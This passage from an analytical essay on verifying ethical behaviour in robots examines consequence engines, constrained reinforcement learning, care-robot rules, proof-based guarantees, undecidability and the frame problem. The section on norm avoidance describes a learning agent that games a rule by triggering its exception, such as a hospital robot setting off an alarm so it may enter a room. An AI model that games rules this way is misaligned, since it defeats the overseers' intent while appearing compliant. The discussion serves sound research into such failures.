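The aircraft's planner supplied a list of violations with each route, but Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a robot that predicts the consequences of its actions itself. Before it moves, a "consequence engine" simulates each available action and how nearby people and robots are likely to move.

The experiments used e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One had to reach a target while avoiding a hole, and others played humans heading for the hole. The first robot could save a "human" by moving into its path, which made the "human" turn away. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how the robot chooses an action. Each outcome has a danger score for each party, such as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does,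 the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks an action with the least dangerous outcome for the human, even if that means a collision.

With one human, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. This demonstration prompted Bringsjord's lab to look for creative solutions to the dilemma of the two soldiers.

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in Java so that they could check it. Their version first discards every action that is worse for humans than some other action, and then compares the remaining actions by what happens to the robot. They put it in a grid of five squares by five with the hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and at each step each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The results were mixed:

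- The robot always reached its target.
- It was not true that the humans never fell in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and a human.
- Whenever the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human never fell in.
- A second checker, PRISM, which calculates probabilities, showed that the first human never fell in and the second did so with probability 0.71875.

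The third result is better than one would expect, since two humans might need rescuing at the same moment. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to an accident of the grid. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, and whenever both humans were in danger, the hole lay between the robot and the second human, so the robot never had safe paths to both. The proof is correct, but it does not show that the robot can handle two emergencies at once, and the e-pucks mostly could not.

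A more general check replaced the grid with four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a human or the robot falling into the hole, and a human or the robot colliding with something. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four. In every case, the engine chose an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it predicted the same for all the others. This proof covers only the choice rule, so it does not depend on the grid's layout or on whether the predictions are true.

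The physical e-pucks instead added up weighted scores for closeness to the goal, danger to the robot and danger to the humans, and took the action with the highest total. Dennis and colleagues point out that suitable weights make this method behave like the strict rule, and that Winfield's group had chosen such weights. Even so, the proofs apply to the Java version, not to the e-pucks used in the experiments.

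The strict rule also has awkward consequences. A robot following it cannot come slightly too close to a person, even to avoid being destroyed, because any harm to a human outweighs any harm to the robot. The rule also covers only the next action, so it may lead the robot into a position where every remaining action is bad. And because the engine adds up the harm to humans, three collisions would score 12 on Winfield's scale, which is worse than the 10 for one fall into the hole. The aircraft's ranking never adds up slight harms in this way.

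Winfield's group later moved to small humanoid NAO robots. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), their engine samples some possible actions instead of simulating all of them. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues then put the ethical reasoning into a separate layer on top of the robot's ordinary controller and tested it with one NAO playing the human.

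In that system, a governor ranks two or three proposed tasks by Asimov's laws. For each pair of tasks and each law, the checker tried all three possibilities: one task is better, the other is better, or they are equal. Dennis and Fisher report that the governor chose a task that violated the third law, which tells a robot to protect itself, only when every alternative violated the first or second. The ranking works only if the comparisons never form a cycle. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that they don't, assuming that distances behave normally. For example, if one position is closer to a danger than a second, and the second is closer than a third, then the first is closer than the third.

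Simulation favours consequentialist ethics. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield accepts that the robot is a consequentialist. He says it is much easier to see how to build such a robot than one that follows duties or virtues, because a robot can estimate consequences.

### Putting duties on a robot that learns

People wrote the rules by which all these robots choose actions. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns such a rule from rewards. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for entering each state. The learned rule, called a policy, picks one action for each state. Once the policy is fixed, the only uncertainty is which state each action will lead to, so a model checker can calculate the probability that the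 robot will behave in a given way.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate a robot's mission from its duties. The mission is expressed as a reward to maximise, such as a reward for helping an elderly person through the morning quickly. Each duty is a formula that the robot's policy must satisfy, such as "with probability at least 0.8, the robot eventually delivers the drug".

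Makarova and Abbas's logic derives duties from optimal actions, as Horty's does, but the best action is the one with the highest expected value. Taken literally, this means a robot rewarded only for speed has only duties that serve speed. They avoid this by supposing that any other duty comes from a second reward, which engineers don't write down because they state the duty directly as a formula. Makarova and Abbas admit that this seems to go against the basic premise of such logics, that obligations come from utilities.

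The procedure improves a policy step by step:

1. Start with any policy that satisfies the duty.
2. In a given state, work out for each action how likely the robot is to satisfy the duty if it takes that action and then follows the current policy.
3. Discard the actions for which this probability is too low.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if it is better than the current one.
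5. Go through all the states until nothing changes.

Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that this switching always ends in a policy that satisfies the duty and that no single permitted change would improve. They argue that each switch preserves the duty and increases the reward, and that there are finitely many policies, so the switching must stop.

The claim that each switch preserves the duty is wrong for the procedure as printed. Suppose a robot must deliver a drug with probability at least 0.8. It first takes a lift, which works with probability 0.9. Upstairs, a careful route succeeds with probability 0.95, and a faster route, which earns more reward, succeeds with probability 0.85.

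- With the careful route, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the policy satisfies the duty.
- The procedure considers the choice upstairs on its own. The faster route succeeds from there with probability 0.85, which is above 0.8, so the robot switches to it.
- The overall probability is now 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is too low, and no later step restores it.

A simple fix is for the procedure to recalculate the probability from the robot's starting point before accepting a switch. With this test, the argument for the theorem works.

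The experiments used two tiny models. In the first, which had four states, the robot had to reach a given state with probability at least 0.4. The starting policy reached it with probability 0.44 and had a value of 69.98. After two switches, the robot was certain to reach the state and the value was 71.05, which a comparison of all policies confirmed as the best. In the second, a robot moved around a six-state grid, and the procedure got stuck in a policy that satisfied the duty but had a lower value than the best one.

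Makarova and Abbas then let the robot sometimes pick a permitted action at random, to help it escape such dead ends. When the duty was to reach a goal with probability at least 0.85 without first entering a hazard, the most successful setting produced the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. The theorem does not cover these runs, because a random choice can lower the reward. Each experiment took less than a fifth of a second on a laptop, but a real robot has far more than six states, and the procedure requires the probabilities in advance.

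### Learning to get round a rule

A duty written as a fixed formula allows only the exceptions someone has written into it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, proposes a system in which advisers argue about exceptions. The learner (Pinocchio) does whatever earns a reward, while the advisers (Jiminy Cricket) represent parties such as the user, the police and the manufacturer. Each adviser can give reasons why a norm does or does not apply in the present situation, and one reason can defeat another. For instance, a taxi must not speed, but one adviser might argue that a sick passenger justifies an exception, and another might reply that the passenger is not seriously ill. A judging component works out which norms remain in force and whether the learner has violated them.

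Alcaraz trained learners in four versions of a simulated taxi world and also developed an algorithm that extracts the advisers' arguments from data, so that people don't have to write them all by hand. The thesis proves nothing about how the trained taxi will behave, and it lists formal guarantees as future work.

Its most useful contribution for this subject may be the idea of norm avoidance. If a norm has exceptions, a learner can get more reward by bringing an exception about. In the earlier example of table manners, a diner would be doing this by ordering asparagus so as to eat with their fingers. A hospital robot that may enter a room only when an alarm is sounding could learn to set off the alarm. A model checker would find no violation, because the robot never enters the room without an alarm.

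It is hard to forbid a robot from switching off norms without forbidding too much, since it may have a good reason to do something that happens to switch one off. Alcaraz's tests therefore vary whether the learner or something else creates the exception, whether the learner can reach its goal while fully complying with the norms, and whether a second goal would lead it through the exception anyway.

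### Three proposals from 2026

Three other recent proposals aim to make robots follow ethical rules, but they differ greatly in what they prove. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) checks timed rules for a care robot. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) uses a language model to stop a robot arm. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes using ethical properties to guide an AI system throughout its development.

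| | Result | What the result is about | Main assumptions | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot rules | Proofs that rules conflict or that a design breaks them | The rules and a model of the robot's design | The robot recognises falls, refusals and smoke, and its code matches the design | A prototype on a TIAGo mobile robot, but the proofs concern the model |
| Robot arm governor | No proof, and about 73% accuracy in classifying descriptions | A language model | The description of a task reveals the danger | None, only simulated tasks |
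| Formal Raising | A ranking of actions, but no proof about a trained system | A small program that works on yes-or-no facts | The facts and the priorities are right | None |

**Rules for a care robot.** Calinescu and colleagues call their norms SLEEC rules, after the initials of the five kinds of norm in their title. A rule names a trigger, a response, usually a time limit, and any exceptions. Two of the rules for the care robot are:

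- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

A model checker finds that these two rules conflict. Suppose someone falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call by the third minute and must not call before the fourth. The rules are consistent in Marcus's sense because both could be obeyed in a home without fires or falls, so her check would miss this kind of conflict. Calinescu and colleagues resolve it by shortening the ban on calling to one minute.

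Another tool checks the rules against the robot's purpose and finds a worse problem. The robot would never call for help for an unconscious person, who needs it most but cannot agree to the call. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and refuses, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising a reply. However, the software guard that Calinescu and colleagues describe for enforcing the revised rule blocks the call unless the person agrees or there is a more urgent reason, such as smoke, so it would bring back the original fault.

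The last stage checks a model of the robot's design against the rules. In one example, engineers design the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker returns a sequence of events in which a person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot takes five minutes to call for help. The TIAGo prototype has helped with cooking and responded to a simulated fall, which shows that a real robot can do these things but not that it always does them in time.

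**A governor for a robot arm.** The governor reads a description of a task in English and estimates the probability that the task is unethical. It turns this into a risk score:

risk = 0.6 × (probability of "unethical") + 0.2 × (1 − the larger of the two probabilities) + 0.2 × (variance of the two probabilities)

If the language model's score for a task is below a threshold, the robot arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position. It would be easy to prove that the arm always stops when the score is too high, but the proof is of little use if the score is wrong. On 2,782 test descriptions, the model accepted 419 of the 1,285 unethical ones, or about a third. It also got worse at judging new examples as training went on, a sign that it was memorising the training examples.

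The formula also has a flaw. Its second term is meant to raise the risk when the model's prediction is uncertain. The third term uses the variance of two probabilities that add up to 1, which is greatest when the prediction is certain and zero when the probabilities are equal, so it partly cancels the second term. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut stress that the governor evaluates the intention behind a task and does not sense hazards. "Put the knife on the table" looks harmless even if someone's hand is there, so the arm would need a separate safety system for such hazards.

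In **Formal Raising**, Drechsler and Plump build on a proposal to teach language models values from the start of training instead of adding them at the end. They add a list of explicit properties, each with a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. A short C program compares possible actions from the highest priority down, much as the unmanned aircraft compares its plans. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program ranks lying above telling the truth, because the truth would endanger a life. This case needs no special exception, and the program still records the lie as a violation. If two actions are equal at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide.

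Some properties are strict, and the program applies them before the others. In the published list, non-discrimination is the only strict property, while protecting life is an ordinary property that other considerations can outweigh. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the strict rule with a choice between discrimination and a minor inconvenience, but the program would also let someone die if the only way to save them involved a discriminatory criterion. Some overseers might want this, but they should know about it before the robot faces such a choice.

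Drechsler and Plump outline a plan to turn the program's verdicts into training examples and send the cases it cannot decide to a human teacher, but they have not trained a system this way. They consider it unrealistic to verify the inner workings of a large language model with current techniques, and suggest checking its tool calls and other critical decisions instead. Even after training, the program would therefore have to check each action before the robot performs it.

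## What exactly does the guarantee of ethical correctness cover?

The founding papers of the logicist approach made strong claims for checking a robot's actions by proof. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted behaviour that is "certifiably ethical", and wrote that under code O* "neither robot can perform a misdeed". The subtitle of *Piagetian Roboethics via Category Theory* speaks of decisions "guaranteed to be ethically correct". A proof can support such claims only under certain conditions, so the guarantee is really a conditional. Every action the robot takes is permissible if:

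1. the ethical code is right;
2. the formalisation is faithful to the code;
3. the domain description is true;
4. the theorem prover is sound, so it never derives anything that does not follow;
5. the robot is obedient, so it acts only when the prover has derived a permission.

These conditions are enough to ensure that every action the robot performs is permissible. Because the robot is obedient, it performs an action only if the prover has derived a permission for it. Because the prover is sound and the domain description is true, the formal code permits the action in the robot's actual situation. Because the formalisation is faithful, the overseers' English code permits it too, and because that code is right, the action is permissible.

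If any one condition fails, the argument breaks down even when the other four hold:

| Condition that fails | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The code is right | Under code J, R1 proves that it ought to end H1's life support, and ends it |
| The formalisation is faithful | The code requires a doctor's approval, the formula requires only a staff member's, and a porter approves the drug |
| The domain description is true | The file lists no allergies, but the patient is allergic to penicillin |
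| The prover is sound | A bug produces a permission that does not follow |
| The robot is obedient | The controller releases a drug although the prover has found no proof |

The overseers' confidence in the robot should therefore depend on their confidence that all five conditions hold. If each has a 99% chance of holding, independently of the others, the probability that all five hold is about 95%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 59%. The robot may still behave well when a condition fails, but the proof then gives no reason to expect it. Bringsjord and colleagues describe their objective as maximising the probability of certifiably ethical behaviour, which is more accurate than calling such behaviour "guaranteed".

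The conditional also covers only the actions a robot takes, so a robot could satisfy it while neglecting a duty. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted robots to perform their obligatory actions too. This requires the prover to find every duty in time for the robot to act, which a sound prover may fail to do.

Without the condition that the code is right, we can conclude only that every action the robot takes is permissible *under code C*, a qualification that the phrase "ethically correct" leaves out. Similarly, knowing that an action is legal in France doesn't tell us whether it is legal elsewhere or whether the law is just. R1's proof under code J that it may end H1's life support is as valid as its proof under O* that it may continue it. Both actions are "certifiably ethical" in the 2006 sense, which requires only a proof that the action is at least permissible.

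Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is "impotent" if people cannot formulate a code for the robot. They strongly recommend against using robots in life-or-death situations where experts cannot state the governing principles in clear English, but experts may state a principle clearly and still be wrong.

### Who chooses the code?

In the hospital example, Bringsjord and colleagues choose among four candidate codes by checking whether the prover can derive the best outcome, (+!!), from each one. It can do so only from O*. But someone had to label an outcome (+!!) before the search began, and so had already judged that it was best for H1 to stay on life support and H2 to get her drug on time.

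Suppose an overseer who cares more about the waiting lists and the budget attaches the label to the opposite outcome:

(Δ[R1]term ∧ Δ[R2]delay) → (+!!)

Now J* passes and O* fails. The proof has the same thirteen steps, with the robots' roles exchanged, and is just as valid. The search finds a code that leads to the outcome people already prefer, so the search cannot be a reason for preferring that outcome.

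Rule utilitarians also choose rules by their results. A Kantian might choose O* because ending H1's life support would use her merely as a means, and would not need to rank the outcomes first. The selection procedure in the example puts outcomes before duties, although its outcome labels are not numbers. It is also unclear who selects the code. Bringsjord and colleagues introduce the codes as candidates for the robots to select, but later remark that human overseers will "(hopefully!)" have required O*. If the robots chose their code this way, the outcome labels would determine which code they followed, so the overseers would have to take as much care over the labels as over any rule.

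Bringsjord and colleagues reply that they "express no preferences over ethical theories" and see their task as providing technology that supports other people's preferences. On this view, the overseers are responsible for the ethics and the engineers for the robot's fidelity to it. This division is reasonable, and it stops the overseers from blaming a malfunction when a robot does something terrible that its code permits. But the value of fidelity depends on the code. A robot that followed J perfectly would never leave H1 on life support, though one that followed it unreliably sometimes would.

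The division is also less clean in practice. Engineers make ethical choices when they set the threshold for net benefit in the doctrine of double effect, or the rank of a concern in an aircraft's planner, whether or not an overseer has approved those choices.

### Premises that contradict each other

Even a good code gives no protection if the robot's premises are inconsistent. Suppose the admissions file states that H1 is in room 4 (r), and the ward file states that she is not:

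1. r. Given, from the admissions file.
2. ¬r. Given, from the ward file.
3. r ∨ ¬⊙[R1]¬term. From line 1, since a true statement stays true when one adds "or" and anything else.
4. ¬⊙[R1]¬term. From lines 2 and 3.

By line 4, R1 has no duty to keep life support on, so R1 is permitted to end it. The same steps would permit any other action, and similar steps would prove every action forbidden. The deontic explosion described earlier required two conflicting duties, but here a clerical error about a room is enough. Because two contradictory files cannot both be true, the guarantee still holds as a conditional but no longer applies to this robot.

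Asimov's first law shows how a plausible code can produce the same result. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch the kind of formula it requires:

∀x ∀y ∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙[x]¬p))

In words, if a state of affairs p would injure a human, every robot ought to see to it that p does not come about. If an earthquake would injure H1, the formula gives R1 a duty to prevent the earthquake. R1 cannot do so, and in Horty's logic "ought" implies "can", so the result is a contradiction. Engineers could limit the formula to injuries the robot can prevent. But if two patients stop breathing and R1 can save either but not both, the contradiction returns, as in the case of the two soldiers and one health pack. R1 could then prove any action permissible, so the logic would not help it choose what to do.

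The main safeguard is a model finder, which looks for a situation in which all the premises are true. Finding one shows that the premises are consistent. Every counter-model is such a situation, so the counter-model that showed why code O does not ensure the best outcome also showed that O's premises are consistent. The overseers would have to repeat the check whenever the recorded facts change, which in a hospital may be every few minutes. A less demanding test is to have the prover search, before each action, for a proof that the action is forbidden. If it finds proofs of both permission and prohibition, something is wrong with the premises.

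Arithmetic makes consistency harder to check. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a hospital robot's vocabulary to include all the standard arithmetic functions. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, cites Gödel's result that a consistent system capable of elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A model of the whole numbers is also infinite, so a model finder that searches only for finite models will not find one. Engineers can avoid both problems by restricting the numbers to a fixed range, since the doses and times used on a ward are limited.

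### What a prover can settle

Murakami's version of Horty's logic, MADL, is decidable, so a suitable program always reaches an answer, though it may take a very long time. Lyon and van Berkel cite a 2008 result on the underlying logic of agency, which lacks "ought". It shows that with several agents, deciding whether a formula is consistent is NEXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows at least exponentially with the length of the formula. Adding "ought" cannot make the problem easier. Short formulas like those in the hospital example cause no trouble.

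MADL also has no quantifiers, so it can't express the formula for Asimov's first law. On a ward with two robots, ten patients and fifty listed injuries, engineers could replace the law with a thousand formulas, one for each combination, and keep the logic decidable. But those formulas would not cover a visitor, because a rule that covers everyone needs the quantifier "for all".

In first-order logic, which can express "for all", a prover can confirm that something follows but cannot always confirm that it does not. It can try all possible proofs in order of length, so it will eventually find one if one exists, but otherwise the search may never end. Stenseke describes a remedy for some simpler logics, in which every unprovable formula has a finite counter-model. Searching for a proof and a finite counter-model at the same time guarantees that one of the searches will succeed.

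In first-order logic the remedy can fail on very ordinary premises. Suppose the domain description includes three axioms about time:

- If one moment is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, the first is later than the third.
- No moment is later than itself.
- Every moment has a later one.

Only an infinite series of moments satisfies all three formulas. If R1 asks whether it may open the blinds, and the code does not mention blinds, no proof exists and every counter-model contains infinitely many moments. The search for a proof and the search for a counter-model can therefore both run forever. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the prover's task partly by the number of formulas, but three short ones are enough to prevent an answer.

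### Acting before the search is over

A robot must therefore decide whether to act even though the prover's search may not finish. It could follow a *permission rule* and act only if the prover has proved that the action is permitted, or a *prohibition rule* and act unless the prover has proved that the action is prohibited. Stenseke describes a similar distinction in deontic logic between strong permission, which must be explicit, and weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition.

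| When time runs out | Permission rule | Prohibition rule |
|---|---|---|
| The prover has derived a permission | Acts | Acts |
| The prover has derived a prohibition | Does not act | Does not act |
| The code is silent | Does not act | Acts |
| A proof of permission exists, but the prover has not found it | Does not act, needlessly | Acts |
| A proof of prohibition exists, but the prover has not found it | Does not act | Acts wrongly |

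The conditional guarantee uses the permission rule. This rule is safer because an unfinished search can make the robot miss an opportunity but not perform a forbidden action. The prohibition rule needs a prover that finds every relevant prohibition before the robot moves, which no first-order prover is guaranteed to do. If the premises are inconsistent, however, the prohibition rule is safer, because it stops the robot once the prover has found the contradiction, while the permission rule allows everything. For extra caution, a robot could combine the rules by requiring a proof of permission and also searching for a prohibition.

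Duties to act remove most of the permission rule's advantage. Suppose R2 ought to give H2 a painkiller by ten o'clock, and at one minute to ten the prover is still searching. The permission rule stops R2 from acting, so R2 breaks its duty. Counting waiting as an action that needs its own proof does not help, because R2 must either give the drug by ten or not, and it may lack a proof of permission for either.

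Let g mean that the patient gets the painkiller by ten. Axiom A3 of standard deontic logic (SDL) excludes conflicting duties, so ¬Og ∨ ¬O¬g is a theorem. At least one of g and ¬g is therefore permitted, but logic alone cannot determine which. A better solution is to prepare a fallback action, such as leaving a ventilator running, and prove before the robot goes on duty that this action is permitted in every situation the robot might reach. In the painkiller case, there may be no such fallback.

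Clauses F1 and F3b of the formalised doctrine of double effect raise a different problem, because they require that the prover *cannot* derive a prohibition or an intention to bring about a bad effect. Failing to find a proof does not show that none exists, and DCEC has no counter-models to settle questions about intention. If engineers treat a time-out as "not provable", they reintroduce the prohibition rule into a system that was supposed to prove its actions permissible. A slower computer would then approve more actions, because it would find fewer of these proofs before timing out.

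Engineers can correct F1 by requiring a proof of permission instead. For F3b they would need a proof that the agent does *not* intend the harm, which requires extra rules for deriving the absence of an intention. They could also use a less expressive logic. Stenseke reports that one defeasible deontic logic computes both strong and weak permissions efficiently. But it applies "obligatory" and "permitted" only to simple sentences and their negations, so it has no formula for the duty in Chisholm's paradox that if Jones operates, he tells the patient.

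Bringsjord's group has tried to save time by dividing the work into layers. In their design, which Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce, a fast, shallow layer first checks whether a situation needs ethical deliberation. If it does, a second layer looks for a similar case in which the robot has already made an ethical decision. The slower prover for DCEC runs only if that search fails, with a still more expressive logic in reserve.

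Using faster layers before the provers is a sensible way to use limited time, but it narrows what the guarantee covers. If the shallow first layer misses an ethical problem, the robot acts without a proof that its action is permitted. If the second layer finds a convincing analogy, the robot acts on that instead of a proof. The guarantee then applies only to situations that reach the provers, unless engineers can show that the faster layers never approve anything the provers would reject.

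### The engineer and the halting problem

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that there are moral decisions no computer can make, even with complete information and unlimited time. In their thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. She claims to have reformed and hands over the source code. A robot guard must release her if the software is safe, and keep her in custody if any input would make it direct a train at people working on the track. The code always determines which choice is right.

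The argument uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. No program answers this correctly in every case:

1. Suppose program A does.
2. Write a program A′ that takes any program B and asks A whether B stops when given its own code as input. If the answer is yes, A′ loops forever. If it is no, A′ stops.
3. Run A′ on its own code. If it stops, A must have answered yes, so A′ loops forever. If it does not stop, A must have answered no, so A′ stops.
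4. Both cases are contradictory, so A does not exist.

Englert and colleagues then turn any halting question into a question about the switch. Given a program B and an input y, they write switch software that, on receiving a signal of length n, simulates the first n steps of B on y. The software sends the train towards the workers if B stops within those steps, and onto the safe track otherwise. It always finishes quickly, but it is dangerous on some signal exactly when B stops on y. A guard that judged all such software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

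The proof is sound, but it leaves part of the guarantee intact. A guard that tests signals one after another will eventually find a fatal one if the software is malicious, but this testing can't always confirm that safe software is safe. A guard that followed the permission rule would therefore never release a saboteur, so its releases would all be permissible. It would fail only in its duty to release innocent engineers, whom it might hold forever.

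In a military version of the story, a drone must use deadly force against a convoy of self-driving vehicles if and only if their control software is malicious. People could die while the guard waits. Englert and colleagues conclude, partly because of the undecidability result, that nobody should develop lethal autonomous weapons. They concede that the theorem concerns the worst case, so the difficult programs may be rare and artificial.

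Their own recommendation suggests a way around the problem for less dangerous machines. They want manufacturers to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. The guard then only has to check a finite proof step by step, which always ends, rather than work out whether arbitrary software is safe. The engineer has a reason to write software simple enough to prove safe, and the hospital can require the same of its robot's manufacturer.

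Real machines also have finite memories, so a model checker could in principle examine every state of a real switch controller. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can check arbitrary AI models. They propose building the guarantee into a system's architecture, together with a constraint that makes the system stop after finitely many steps.

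In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that this helps only with one fixed system at a time. Checking such a system is possible in principle, though it may take too long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no algorithm can predict in general whether a certified system will stay safe after it modifies itself.

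A hospital needs a certificate only for the robot on its ward, not for all finite systems, and it needs a new one after each change to the software. It could refuse any update that lacks a new proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code as a sacrifice, which is fair, because it rules out improvements that nobody could prove safe, but the sacrifice seems small for a robot that carries drugs.

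Others have drawn conclusions about morality from Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting result. It states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the function that an arbitrary program computes. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that the theorem does not in general show whether traits such as being moral are decidable. For example, two cars can respond identically to every input, yet only one might comply with the doctrine of double effect, because the doctrine also concerns what each car intends. Rice's theorem covers properties of inputs and outputs, so it does not directly apply to whether a car complies.

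### Looking further or looking wider

A robot that can reach a decision in principle may still have too little time to consider everything that matters. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) separate two demands on the robot's resources. *Breadth*, b, is the number of individuals or groups the robot distinguishes plus the number of interactions between them. *Depth*, H, is the number of steps ahead for which it works out consequences. In their simplified model, the resources required are αb + βbHᵖ, where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. With fixed resources, greater breadth means less depth. If p is 1 and the available resources are large, doubling the breadth roughly halves the number of steps the robot can look ahead.

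They illustrate the danger of shallow reasoning with a small simulated social network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector". A moderator can sanction only the extremists or sanction the connector as well. The scores measure polarisation and disagreement over time, and a score closer to zero is better:

| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
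| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks only two steps ahead sanctions the connector, because the backlash comes later. It could correctly prove that this is the better option over two steps, but the proof would be of little use to overseers whose code requires the better result in the long run. The short horizon makes the formalisation unfaithful, so the guarantee's condition is not met. Too little breadth has a similar effect. If the moderator treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it cannot choose the better option.

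Rules reduce the work because the robot can discard any plan that breaks one. But Kanwal and colleagues point out that the set of acceptable plans shrinks as the robot considers more people or looks further ahead, and may become empty. A robot with strict rules against harm might find an action permissible only because it considered its own patient and ignored the rest of the ward. If it considered everyone on the ward, it might find no permissible action at all.

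The cost formula is a modelling assumption, not a measurement of real robots, so it can't show how much time a hospital robot needs. But the trade-off is hard to dispute for a robot with a fixed budget. Stenseke goes further and concludes from a survey of such limits that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This applies to machines that always find the ideal answer. The conditional guarantee requires less, because a robot can prove that an action is permitted without proving it is the best, unless its ethical code permits only the best.

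### Can a utilitarian car be ethically correct?

Act utilitarianism, which judges each action by whether it produces the greatest net good, is such a code. In 2016 Bringsjord and a co-author predicted that car makers would favour this theory, and argued that it would make an ethically correct self-driving car impossible. They based this on the old objection that utilitarianism demands too much, rather than on the trolley problem, which they expect to be very rare on real roads.

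In their example, a person donates to a charity after seeing its appeal, then sets out to buy groceries. On the way, the person gives the grocery money to a beggar, then remembers that a nearby shelter needs volunteers. A consistent utilitarian may never buy the groceries. Self-driving cars would face the same demands on a larger scale, because a network of them could share what they perceive and coordinate their plans. If a car is taking a passenger to the airport when the network reports a stranger who urgently needs a lift to hospital, the stranger's need outweighs the passenger's flight. After that trip, there will be somebody else whose need also outweighs it.

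The argument gives car makers a good reason to reject act utilitarianism as a code, but it does not show that a car following that code would be impossible to build. A car that abandons its passenger because it has proved that this does more good is acting permissibly under its code, so it is ethically correct by the 2006 standard. To call it incorrect, we have to judge the code by some other standard, such as the belief that people may pursue their own plans. Bringsjord and his co-author rely on that belief, although they also hold that logicians can mechanise ethical control for whichever theory people select.

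A utilitarian could also dispute the prediction. If cars regularly abandoned their passengers, people would stop relying on them, and a utilitarian would count that loss as well. It might outweigh the benefit of many small detours, though probably not the benefit of saving a life.

A stronger argument for "impossible" is computational. To prove that an action is permitted under act utilitarianism, a car must prove that no available alternative is better. Thirty cars with two options each have more than a billion joint plans, and the United States has about 250 million cars. An algorithm need not examine every plan separately, but it must still prove that none is better, including plans whose benefits appear only years later. A car that may act only after completing this proof might never start driving.

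Car makers could avoid both problems by limiting where the theory applies. Bringsjord and his co-author consider it "strangely ad hoc" to restrict a utilitarian car's power to do good, but the 2006 method explicitly allows overseers to combine theories. A car's code could give it a duty to take its passenger to the destination, except in emergencies, and use utilities only to choose among safe routes.

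## Does the proof hold for a real robot in the real world?

The guarantee requires a true domain description and an obedient robot, and both are harder to secure in a room full of objects and people than on paper. Briggs illustrates this in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* with a thought experiment from 2012. A robot shares a room with several coloured towers of soda cans. Its only ethical rule is that it must not knock down a tower its operator doesn't own. The operator owns every tower except the red one, which belongs to someone who is absent. The robot can apply such a simple rule perfectly, so if it does wrong, the fault must lie outside its ethical reasoning.

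The robot refuses when the operator orders it to knock down the red tower of cans, but it obeys basic movement commands. When the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it drives through the cans. Its programmers never gave it the rule that driving into a tower knocks it down.

Under the prohibition rule, this robot obeys unless it can prove that obeying would break its code. A permission rule would have required it to prove that the red tower would still be standing after it moved, but that might not have helped. In the event calculus, the theory of events inside DCEC, a state continues until some event ends it. If the robot's files list no event that ends "the red tower is standing", the prover concludes that the tower will survive, and the robot drives into it after proving that the move is permitted. Every formula the programmers wrote may be true, but the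 proof also relies on the false, unwritten assumption that their files list every effect of every action.

### Which consequences matter?

The programmers can easily add a rule about driving into towers. Then they need one for a red tower hidden behind another tower, and one for a neighbouring tower that topples onto the red one. If the robot can also throw things, move towers or repaint them, they need still more rules. Repainting alone could mislead a robot that uses colour to tell who owns what.

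Even if the programmers managed to write all the rules, the robot would still have to work out what follows from them, most of which is irrelevant. With only four movement commands (forwards, backwards, left and right), there are more than a million sequences of ten commands. A robot that checked them all for hidden harm would spend so long checking that it would hardly move.

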